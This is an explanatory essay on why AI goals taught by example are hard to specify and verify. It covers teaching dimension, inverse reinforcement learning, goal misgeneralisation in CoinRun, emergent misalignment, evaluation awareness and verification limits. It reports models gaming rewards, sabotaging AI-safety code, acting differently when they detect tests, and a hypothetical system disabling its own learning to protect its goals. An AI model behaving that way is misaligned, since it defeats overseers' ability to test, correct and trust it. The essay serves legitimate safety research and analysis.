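The class also contains single exceptions. Take a network that classifies black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels. One simple unit can detect any particular target picture. It adds 1 for each black pixel that is also black in the target, subtracts 1 for each black pixel that is white in the target, and fires only if the total reaches the target's number of black pixels. If the network has a spare unit, setting it this way can reverse the network's classification of the target without changing how it classifies any other picture. A teacher who has to allow for every setting of the weights therefore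 has to test all 2^400 possible pictures, which is more than 10^120.

Training probably doesn't produce most of these functions, and a teacher who knew which ones it can produce might need a much shorter test. But nobody has described that smaller class in a way that rules out isolated exceptions, and researchers have deliberately trained networks that misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. Training can also miss a simple rule when there is one. György and colleagues prove that, even when the rule is just a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, a class of learners that includes transformers trained in the usual way can pick up a statistical shortcut instead, unless someone tailors the learner and the data to the task or supplies an enormous number of examples.

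Limiting the size of the learner's rule wouldn't guarantee a short test either. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, considers formulas that combine yes-or-no features using only "and" and "or". Even if the length of these formulas grows only moderately with the number of features, the teaching dimension grows exponentially.

People teach each other complicated concepts with very few examples. In *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*, Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018) give the example of someone told that dollars, euros and yen belong to a concept and that Deutschmarks don't. Most people will guess "currencies that are legal tender today". Hernández-Orallo and Telle show that if the teacher and the learner both prefer simpler concepts, the average number of examples can be finite and small even when the class contains everything a computer program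 can decide.

However, when examples work because of a shared bias, the learner picks the intended concept because it ranks that concept above the others that fit, so the examples are not a complete test. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Telle's illustrations, the learner picks the right concept after two examples, although that concept's probability is only slightly above one half. A teacher who knows exactly how the learner ranks concepts can predict this choice without asking anything. If she doesn't know the ranking, correct answers to questions about the same two examples don't rule out any other concept that fits them. A proof about a network's weights doesn't require describing a class, because it concerns one known program, but it does require access to the weights and a precise statement of what the program should do.

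## Goals for AI systems as concepts taught by example

To prove that a program is correct, someone must first state what it should do. Nobody can write such a statement for a goal like "be helpful" or "drive considerately", so developers teach these goals by example. They may use *demonstrations*, where a person does the task and the learner infers what the person was trying to achieve. They may collect *ratings*, train a model to predict them, and then train the system to get high predicted ratings. Or they may write a program that gives *reward* in situations they have chosen, such as ten points for reaching a coin in a video game.

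*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research proposal on learning from feedback, compares learning what a user wants with learning from labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs. It explicitly assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough.

A goal differs from a sorting rule because the system acts on it, and those actions determine which cases come up. Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 plans. For 999 of them, its learned score equals the teacher's score, which is between 0 and 10. The remaining plan is worthless, but the system scores it at 100. If the teacher checks 20 plans at random, she will miss the error 98 per cent of the time. Yet a system that picks the plan with the highest score will pick the worthless one every time, rather than the one time in 1,000 expected if it picked at random.

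A system's search for the cases that score highest under its concept is enough to undermine the guarantees from random testing, because some of those cases score highly by mistake.

### Smiling faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. What they learned would then be built into more intelligent machines as their basic values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by molecular smiley faces.

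In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from knowing how to classify them. A machine can easily distinguish a molecular smiley from a human smile. But suppose its training data label some smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. One concept that fits these labels includes molecular smileys and another excludes them, so the machine's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

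He also argued that people label examples by considering only the issues those examples raise. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody labelling them would have needed to think about life support.

A machine with the goal of making people smile could learn exactly what its teacher means by a smile and still have the wrong goal, because the teacher wanted people to be happy and used smiles as a sign of it. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

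*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why a strong optimiser tends towards such extremes. Suppose a system scores a future by the number of human-shaped objects that look happy. Almost all such objects so far have been people, about two metres tall, whose lives matter morally. But the score doesn't depend on size or moral worth, so the system makes small dolls, which take few resources to make and so allow a higher count. If the programmers require real humans, the system may drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate people's brains directly, because each rule blocks only one method and the system is still maximising the count.

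Soares also describes a real case in which a search program had to design an oscillating circuit. On a physical board, it used the printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The simulation people had written contained only the features they thought relevant, so it would not have allowed this.

According to Soares, Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw in his proposal. The example is a thought experiment that combines a crude concept with enormous power. Modern systems have much better concepts. When a current language model is asked whether molecular smileys would make the world happier, the answer is normally no. That weakens the prediction that a machine would misunderstand a smile, but it doesn't settle what a machine would pursue.

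### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

A system can know exactly what its makers want but still aim at something else. Soares compares this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but keep using contraceptives. Understanding the process that produced them doesn't change what they want.

People disagree about how much modern models' good understanding of human values should reassure us. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post, Matthew Barnett argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, should become more optimistic. He agreed that they had never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values. But he argued that they had also said it would be hard to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and that GPT-4 could already separate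 them in ordinary cases about as well as a person, in answers that anyone could read. According to Barnett, they reply that the hard part was always making a system care about such a function.

Barnett seems right that this was evidence about one of the two problems, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. But a function that judges ordinary outcomes as well as an average person does might still fail once a powerful system searches for outcomes the function rates highly. In the example with 1,000 plans, the score was right 99.9 per cent of the time.

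A teacher who asks a system which actions are acceptable is testing its understanding, but the system may still act otherwise, just as a learner driver can get full marks on the speed limits and then drive too fast. Developers now face this problem with *authorised scope*, the limits on what an AI agent may do while carrying out a task. An agent that exceeds its authorised scope in a test may have misjudged where the limit was, or it may have represented the limit correctly and gone past it anyway. Clearer examples of the limit might correct the first fault but not the second.

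Teaching is harder if the system already has goals while it is learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that these goals can affect how willing the system is to learn new ones, and whether it tries to manipulate the process. In Soares's example, a system that values happy-looking dolls predicts that more training data would make it score them lower. By its current scores, that would be a loss, so it has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns from the data. A learner that only sorts numbers has no such reason to avoid the example 9.

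### What behaviour reveals about a goal

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system tries to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. Suppose a robot sees Maria choose tea over coffee every morning and has to infer how much reward each drink gives her. The table shows some explanations that fit her choices.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How Maria chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | takes the better drink |
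| 10 | 0 | takes the better drink |
| 6 | 5 | takes the better drink |
| 0 | 0 | takes either, since they are equally good |
| 0 | 1 | takes the worse drink |
| anything | anything | takes tea out of habit |

The first three rows are effectively equivalent, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which choice is best, just as doubling its scores made no difference to the robot on the island. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. They suggest rescaling every reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.

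The fourth row is harder to get rid of. If Maria gets the same reward whatever she does, every choice is optimal, including the ones she makes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 which rewards are consistent with optimal behaviour in general. Her behaviour π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state she can be in. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward she can expect from each state if she keeps acting as usual, with γ reducing the weight of later rewards. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of the states that her usual action and action a lead to. The condition therefore means that she can't gain by changing her usual behaviour. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so the condition holds whatever she does. Amin and Singh accept this and require a method to find the right reward only when the true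 one isn't constant.

The last two rows of the table drop the assumption that Maria chooses well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns rewards into actions. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The robot can't solve this by watching Maria longer, because every reward function would still fit even if it could predict everything she would ever do.

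It is natural to answer that the robot should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. Any pair of planner and reward that explains Maria's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
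- She wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner takes whatever is most rewarding at that moment.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner takes whatever is least rewarding.

A sensible account of Maria is probably more complicated than one in which she wants whatever she does. Suppose she sometimes drinks coffee late in the evening and then lies awake. Most people would say that she wants to sleep and underestimates the effect of coffee. To express this, the robot has to describe all her behaviour and also separate what she wants from her mistakes. Under the simpler account, the sleepless night is a success. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible account also gives another that is almost as simple, in which she wants the opposite.

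As with "green" and "grue", simplicity depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a programming language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Their claim is about languages that most people would consider reasonable, and they call this part of their argument semi-formal.

They conclude that the robot can't derive what counts as a mistake from observation alone, so it needs assumptions about this, called *normative assumptions*. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. One might be that if Maria complains in the morning about having had coffee, she usually means it. Most people would accept this, but the robot can't learn it from her behaviour, because complaining is behaviour too.

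The same difficulty affects ratings. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, they may value confidence, or they may want the truth and have been fooled. A developer who treats every rating as a correct report of what people want assumes the first explanation.

### Choosing situations that separate the candidates

If the robot can assume that Maria chooses well, it can learn more by changing her options. Suppose tea is her favourite drink and water her least favourite, with rewards rescaled to 1 and 0. Her choice of tea over coffee doesn't show whether coffee is nearly as good as tea or barely better than water. The robot can offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a machine that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise. If she takes the machine at p = 0.5, the reward of coffee is at most 0.5, and the robot next tries p = 0.25. Each choice halves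 the remaining range, so seven choices determine the reward of coffee to within 0.01.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can choose any rules for how actions lead from one state to another can recover the reward function, up to rescaling, after a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. They give the examples of a psychologist rearranging a mouse's maze and an engineer asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. If only certain environments are available, always picking the one expected to give the most information is close to the best strategy.

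This is active learning applied to goals, and it depends on strong assumptions. The learner must know how each environment works, all the environments must share the same finite set of states, and the person must behave optimally in each environment. In the simplest version, the learner also sees what the person would do in every state, not just the states she visits.

The drinks machine experiment fails if Maria doesn't choose optimally. Suppose she likes water best and tea least, but always takes the worse option. She would accept and refuse the machine at the same values of p as someone who chose optimally and liked tea best and water least, so the robot would keep bringing her tea. Even a well-chosen environment, which can distinguish two rewards for a known planner, can't distinguish two planner-reward pairs that lead to the same behaviour everywhere.

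*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the same remedy using several tasks. It notes that most earlier methods were designed to reproduce good behaviour in the environments they had seen, which is easier than finding a reward that remains correct in a new task.

### CoinRun

A similar ambiguity arises when the developer supplies the reward directly. It can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

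The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

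The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting coins. The problem was the choice of levels, just as the earlier teacher's problem was the choice of 12, 18 and 30 as examples. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and randomizing its position in more levels improved this further. In a replication by Rohin Shah and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

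Langosco and colleagues found that variety in the training examples does not always help so quickly. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear within a larger region around the corner during training. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese in training.

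In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer intended the goal to be a line.

An agent learned a different kind of proxy in a game with keys and chests. It got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

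In the CoinRun agent's network, the *actor* chooses actions and the *critic* estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave the highest values near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, however, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had learned different wrong concepts, so someone who examined only the critic might have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

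It is also not obvious when a program that misses coins has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how well its path can be predicted by assuming that it pursues some goal and by assuming that it follows a fixed set of reactions. On a small grid, this method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that the program had a goal when it walked to where its target used to be, and about 7 per cent when it got stuck after its starting point changed. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

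### Training on the cases that matter

A developer who has never thought that an agent might learn the goal "go to the right" won't know to include training levels where the coin is somewhere else. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a training method that can find such levels by itself.

The paper first shows why ordinary training may miss the problem. Suppose the highest possible reward in a level is 1, and the coin is away from the end in only 2 per cent of the training levels. An agent that always moves right loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average may stop with this agent. This shows only that an agent could learn the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't predict which of the acceptable goals a network will learn, and Langosco's agents mostly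 did learn to get the coin when its position was random in 2 per cent of levels.

The alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the reward the agent gets in a level and the most any agent could get there. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and training tries to minimize this worst case. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary moves the coin away from the end of the level, much as a teacher answers an equivalence query with a counterexample. If training brings the worst-case regret within 0.02 of the lowest possible, the agent's reward will be within 0.02 of the best possible under any mixture of levels, as long as the agent can see everything relevant about each level.

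In grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training on random levels, but sometimes still produced it. In practice, the adversary is a search program and can overlook levels.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can build, and it holds only if the reward is correct in all of them. In a video game, a line of code can check whether the agent has touched the coin. But for a goal like "make people happy", the teacher doesn't have a reward that is correct in every situation.

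### Extending a concept to a changed world

A teacher's concept may also have no settled meaning in a new situation. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to make diamond, which they define by how carbon atoms bond. The system then develops a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it looks for atoms as a basic category and finds none, its goal no longer refers to anything. It should recognize nuclei with six protons as carbon atoms, but in 2015 nobody had a general method for this.

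Stuart Armstrong calls such breakdowns *model splintering* and the attempt to extend a concept past them *concept extrapolation*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that an old concept may have one clear successor or several. For example, "temperature" once covered both how hot a day feels and what a thermometer measures, which neuroscience and physics now explain separately.

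In one example, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, and pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad". A system trained to tell the two groups apart can use either the facial expression or the word. If it later finds pictures of unsmiling people with the word "happy", it should notice that the expression and the word no longer match and produce a candidate goal for each. The new pictures don't need labels, because they already show the system that the two features can vary separately. A person can then say which feature was meant.

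Armstrong hopes this will also help with the smiling-faces problem. If a system learns from videos of happy people, "produce videos like these" will always fit the data perfectly. He thinks that, for a system that understands the world well, "make actual people happy" should be among the next simplest candidates. If so, ruling out the first candidate would leave something close to the intended goal. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

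Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a method of this kind on Langosco's problem. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always on the right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no reward. The method produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the right-hand end. A person looked at one picture for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The table shows how often each agent got a randomly placed coin in 50,000 test levels.

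| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| New method, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| New method, after the person's choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows that an agent can get the coin often without pursuing it. The ordinary agent got the coin in most levels, but barely more often than an agent that ignored it, because the coin often lay in the agent's path.

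Armstrong and colleagues call this a fourfold improvement, counting only the gain over the first row. A single human choice produced a real gain, but the best agent still misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the title's claim to have solved goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun is too strong. The company that ran the test also owns the method, and the improved agent, unlike the ordinary one, had practised on levels where the two goals called for different behaviour. The method can't offer a choice between candidates that no available case distinguishes. If a system first meets such a case in use, the question may come too late.

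### Narrow lessons with broad results

Training a language model on a few thousand examples of one narrow behaviour can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans or that the user should try something dangerous. The original model never did. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50 per cent for some models.

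Both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms its users" fit the training examples. A control experiment suggests that the model learned something like the second. It kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class. A model trained on these examples wrote insecure code without showing the broader misalignment. In the new context, the same code no longer suggested a malicious assistant.

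Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got stronger results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, and nearly all the answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Researchers tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without behaving badly in other ways. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't achieve this, so they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. The broad solution, in which the model also behaves badly on other subjects, fitted the training data better for the same amount of change to the weights and was less affected by small random disturbances. The network could therefore represent the narrow concept, but ordinary training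 favoured the broad one.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside the models and found a pattern of activity that also appears when a model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. On this account, the model has already learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning can select one of them more easily than it can teach an isolated habit. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment, at least on the questions the researchers asked.

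These experiments used deliberately bad data. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a more realistic cause, *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used in its own training and where such cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

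The most effective remedy they describe changed what the examples implied. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks did not stop it from cheating, but reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Other researchers found the same effect with different unwanted habits and named the method *inoculation prompting*. Like Betley's security class, it gives the model an innocent explanation for the behaviour it is learning.

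Harmless data can still teach a model something unintended. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions about birds using nineteenth-century names. The model then often answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in that century, for instance by naming the telegraph as a recent invention.

In another of their experiments, the training examples showed only the good goals of the robot that protects people in the second Terminator film. When told that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film. No training example contained those goals or that year. A developer who read all of the data would have found nothing objectionable. To think of asking about 1984, the developer would have had to know the films and suspect that they mattered.

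## Testing and inspecting a trained AI system

A developer who has read all the training data and found nothing wrong can still test the finished model by giving it tasks and judging its answers. If she has its weights, she can also try to work out how it produces those answers.

### Answers alone

If two models would answer every question in a test the same way, a developer can't use the test to tell them apart, however it is scored. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) bases a theorem about alignment tests on this point. The theorem compares hypotheses about a model, each specifying how the model would behave in every possible conversation. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a test if each possible result has the same probability under both.

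So far this is the version space again, with conversations in place of numbers. Santos-Grueiro adds models whose behaviour also depends on signs of a test:

π(a | h, z) = the probability that the model does a, given the conversation so far (h) and a signal (z)

A model's behavior can depend on any signal that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, such as invented company names or unusually tidy files. The model doesn't need any notion of a test. A habit tied to the format of test questions is enough, because it produces the same test answers as behaving well on purpose.

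The theorem assumes that the test covers only finitely many conversations, that the hypotheses include models that respond to the signal, and that two of the hypotheses agree throughout the test but differ somewhere outside it. No test of this kind can then show which of the two is true. This conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro says that the result is not a universal impossibility. A teacher who knows that the learner can only hold rules of the form "multiples of k" can choose a test for which the third assumption fails. To show that models that respond to the signal can exist, Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to comply when it saw explicit signs of a test. This is evidence that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, but not that it often does.

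If a model responds to the signal, its behavior in use is uncertain even for the cases that were tested. A frozen program that accepts the number 9 in a test will accept 9 in use. But a language model's input includes the context around a request, such as the date, a set of files and earlier messages. The developer may think she has tested a request when she has tested it only in a context that no user will ever provide.

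Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest difference between any behaviour's probability in tests and its probability in use. I measures how much the model's observations reveal about whether it is being tested or used. If the only clue lets the model guess correctly 60 per cent of the time, I is about 0.02 and V is at most 20 percentage points. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of such tests would therefore misbehave in at most 21 per cent of uses. If the clue is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 86 points, which rules out very little.

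Everything the model observes counts towards I, including the request itself. If users ask for something that testers never ask for, the request alone distinguishes real use from a test. The formula therefore helps only if tests resemble real use in their requests as well as their appearance.

### How well models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, at least in part, that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use and asking up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.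 Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores depend partly on which model wrote the record being judged. Records of real use written by Claude models looked less like tests to every judge, whichever company made it. The writer's identity accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the judges' scores and could change the ranking of the models, so Li and colleagues partially corrected for it. Their benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model with this ability might never use it during a task.

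Other researchers count how often a model mentions testing in its written reasoning. In an experimental training run at OpenAI in 2025, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Li and colleagues, the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of comparable cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The three measurements used different models and tasks, so they don't form a single trend. All three can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

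Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

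A small experiment suggests that at least one newer model behaves differently when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment.

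Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings they come across while working. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually worry that models will behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models inferred what the test was for and were sometimes wrong. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they concluded that they were supposed to respect the warning, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they took it for a malicious instruction that they were supposed to resist. Infobae adds that the test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

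Like a learner given 12, 18 and 30, the models in that study tried to infer the teacher's intention from a case that fitted more than one, and the resulting score made them look worse than they were. A developer who knows that her model recognises tests may therefore still not know whether to adjust its score up or down.

Anthropic audits its models for signs that awareness of being tested affects their choices. One model reviews readings of another model's internal activity, and a judge scores the readings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate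 of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit overstates or understates the risk.

More realistic tests may help only for a time. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment which seemed real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

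### What reading a program can prove

A teacher who can read the rule in a short program's file doesn't have to rely on tests that the program might detect. It would be very useful to have a general verifier that reads the text of any program and always determines correctly whether the program matches the teacher's concept.

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no verifier can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given *semantic* property, meaning one that depends only on what the program computes and not on how it is written. The theorem applies to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

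No verifier can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program accepts exactly the multiples of 3. If a teacher had such a verifier, someone could write a program that contains the verifier and a copy of the program's own text. When the program receives a number, it first runs the verifier on itself. If the verdict is "match", it accepts only multiples of 6. If the verdict is "no match", it accepts exactly the multiples of 3. The verdict is wrong in both cases.

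Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use the same construction for AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume a *judge function* in place of a rule about numbers. This program takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. No verifier can decide for every AI system whether the judge function would return "acceptable" for all its outputs.

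Rice's theorem concerns a verifier that must handle arbitrary programs, always finish and never be wrong. It doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is correct, or building a verifier that answers "can't tell" for some programs. It also doesn't apply directly to an ordinary neural network with inputs of a fixed size, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. A computer could in principle check such a network by trying all 2^L inputs of L bits, but for any large network the search would never end in practice.

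Melo and colleagues therefore propose building systems from a finite set of components already proven to have the desired property, combined only in ways known to preserve it. In their simplest example, a network outputs a confidence that a picture shows a cat. The raw number could be 1.3 or −0.2, but if the final component maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, the result will be in that range whatever the rest of the network does. The guarantee is narrow, since the network can still output 90 per cent confidence that a picture of a dog shows a cat.

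For richer properties, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge function on every output and replacing each output it rejects with a harmless substitute. The combined system always satisfies the judge function, even if the network inside it is badly wrong. But this needs a judge function that captures what people want, and they call defining one the main difficulty. A teacher who could write her concept as a program would have little need to teach it by example. If she trains a second network to act as the judge, the outputs are guaranteed only to satisfy whatever that network has learned.

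The preprint of the same paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), discusses a further problem that agents bring. An agent calls a language model repeatedly, and the loop may never stop. A judge function that approves each output gives no guarantee about the whole sequence. The preprint recommends forcing the system, after a limited number of steps, into one of a small number of final states, perhaps about 32, so that specialists can examine each one. It adds that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned. Stopping only makes it possible to settle the question by computation.

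### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks what a verifier for AI systems could achieve if it also had to be fast. The paper exists in two versions, from March and May 2026. The May version names three desirable properties:

- *Soundness* means that the verifier never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Completeness* means that it certifies every aligned system, with a certificate that covers all possible inputs.
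- *Tractability* means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

According to Agarwal, any two of these are possible together, but not all three. The table shows what remains when a developer gives one up.

| Property given up | What the developer can still have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | A correct verdict on every network, after a possibly enormous wait | Exact solvers for small networks |
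| Completeness | Certificates she can trust, but only for a limited region of inputs | Methods that calculate bounds on a network's output |
| Soundness | A quick verdict on every system, which may be wrong | Test scores and ratings |

The first argument for the trilemma is about computation. Researchers have proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is *NP-complete*, which means that no method is fast on all such networks unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. This limits verifiers that must handle the hardest networks, but a developer's network may be easier to check. Agarwal uses Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation, but notes that deployed language models are not strictly such systems because their memory and precision are limited.

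The second argument is that a fast verifier can ask only a limited number of questions, and for any finite set of questions, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same answers. Agarwal illustrates this with rules that accept every number above a cut-off between 0 and 1. A system counts as aligned if its cut-off is at most 0.05. Systems with cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers in the range between the two, so a verifier that never asks about that range can't tell them apart.

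The example doesn't support the general claim very well. A tester who knows that the boundary between aligned and misaligned is 0.05 can ask whether the system accepts 0.05. If it does, its cut-off is below 0.05 and it is aligned. If it doesn't, it is misaligned, unless its cut-off is exactly 0.05. Agarwal gets a larger gap by fixing the questions first and then placing the boundary between two of them.

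More importantly, a verifier that can open the system can read the cut-off and compare it with 0.05, without asking the system anything. Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the system itself, including its parameters, but the second argument applies only to a verifier that sees just the system's answers. The trilemma doesn't depend on this argument, because the first one already rules out having all three properties at once for large classes of networks.

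The March version required *generality*, a verdict that holds over all possible inputs, whereas the May version requires completeness. The March version also included Agarwal's claim, dropped in May, that two systems could give identical outputs on every input but have different internal goals, and therefore behave differently under new conditions. The supporting evidence concerned systems that had behaved identically in training.

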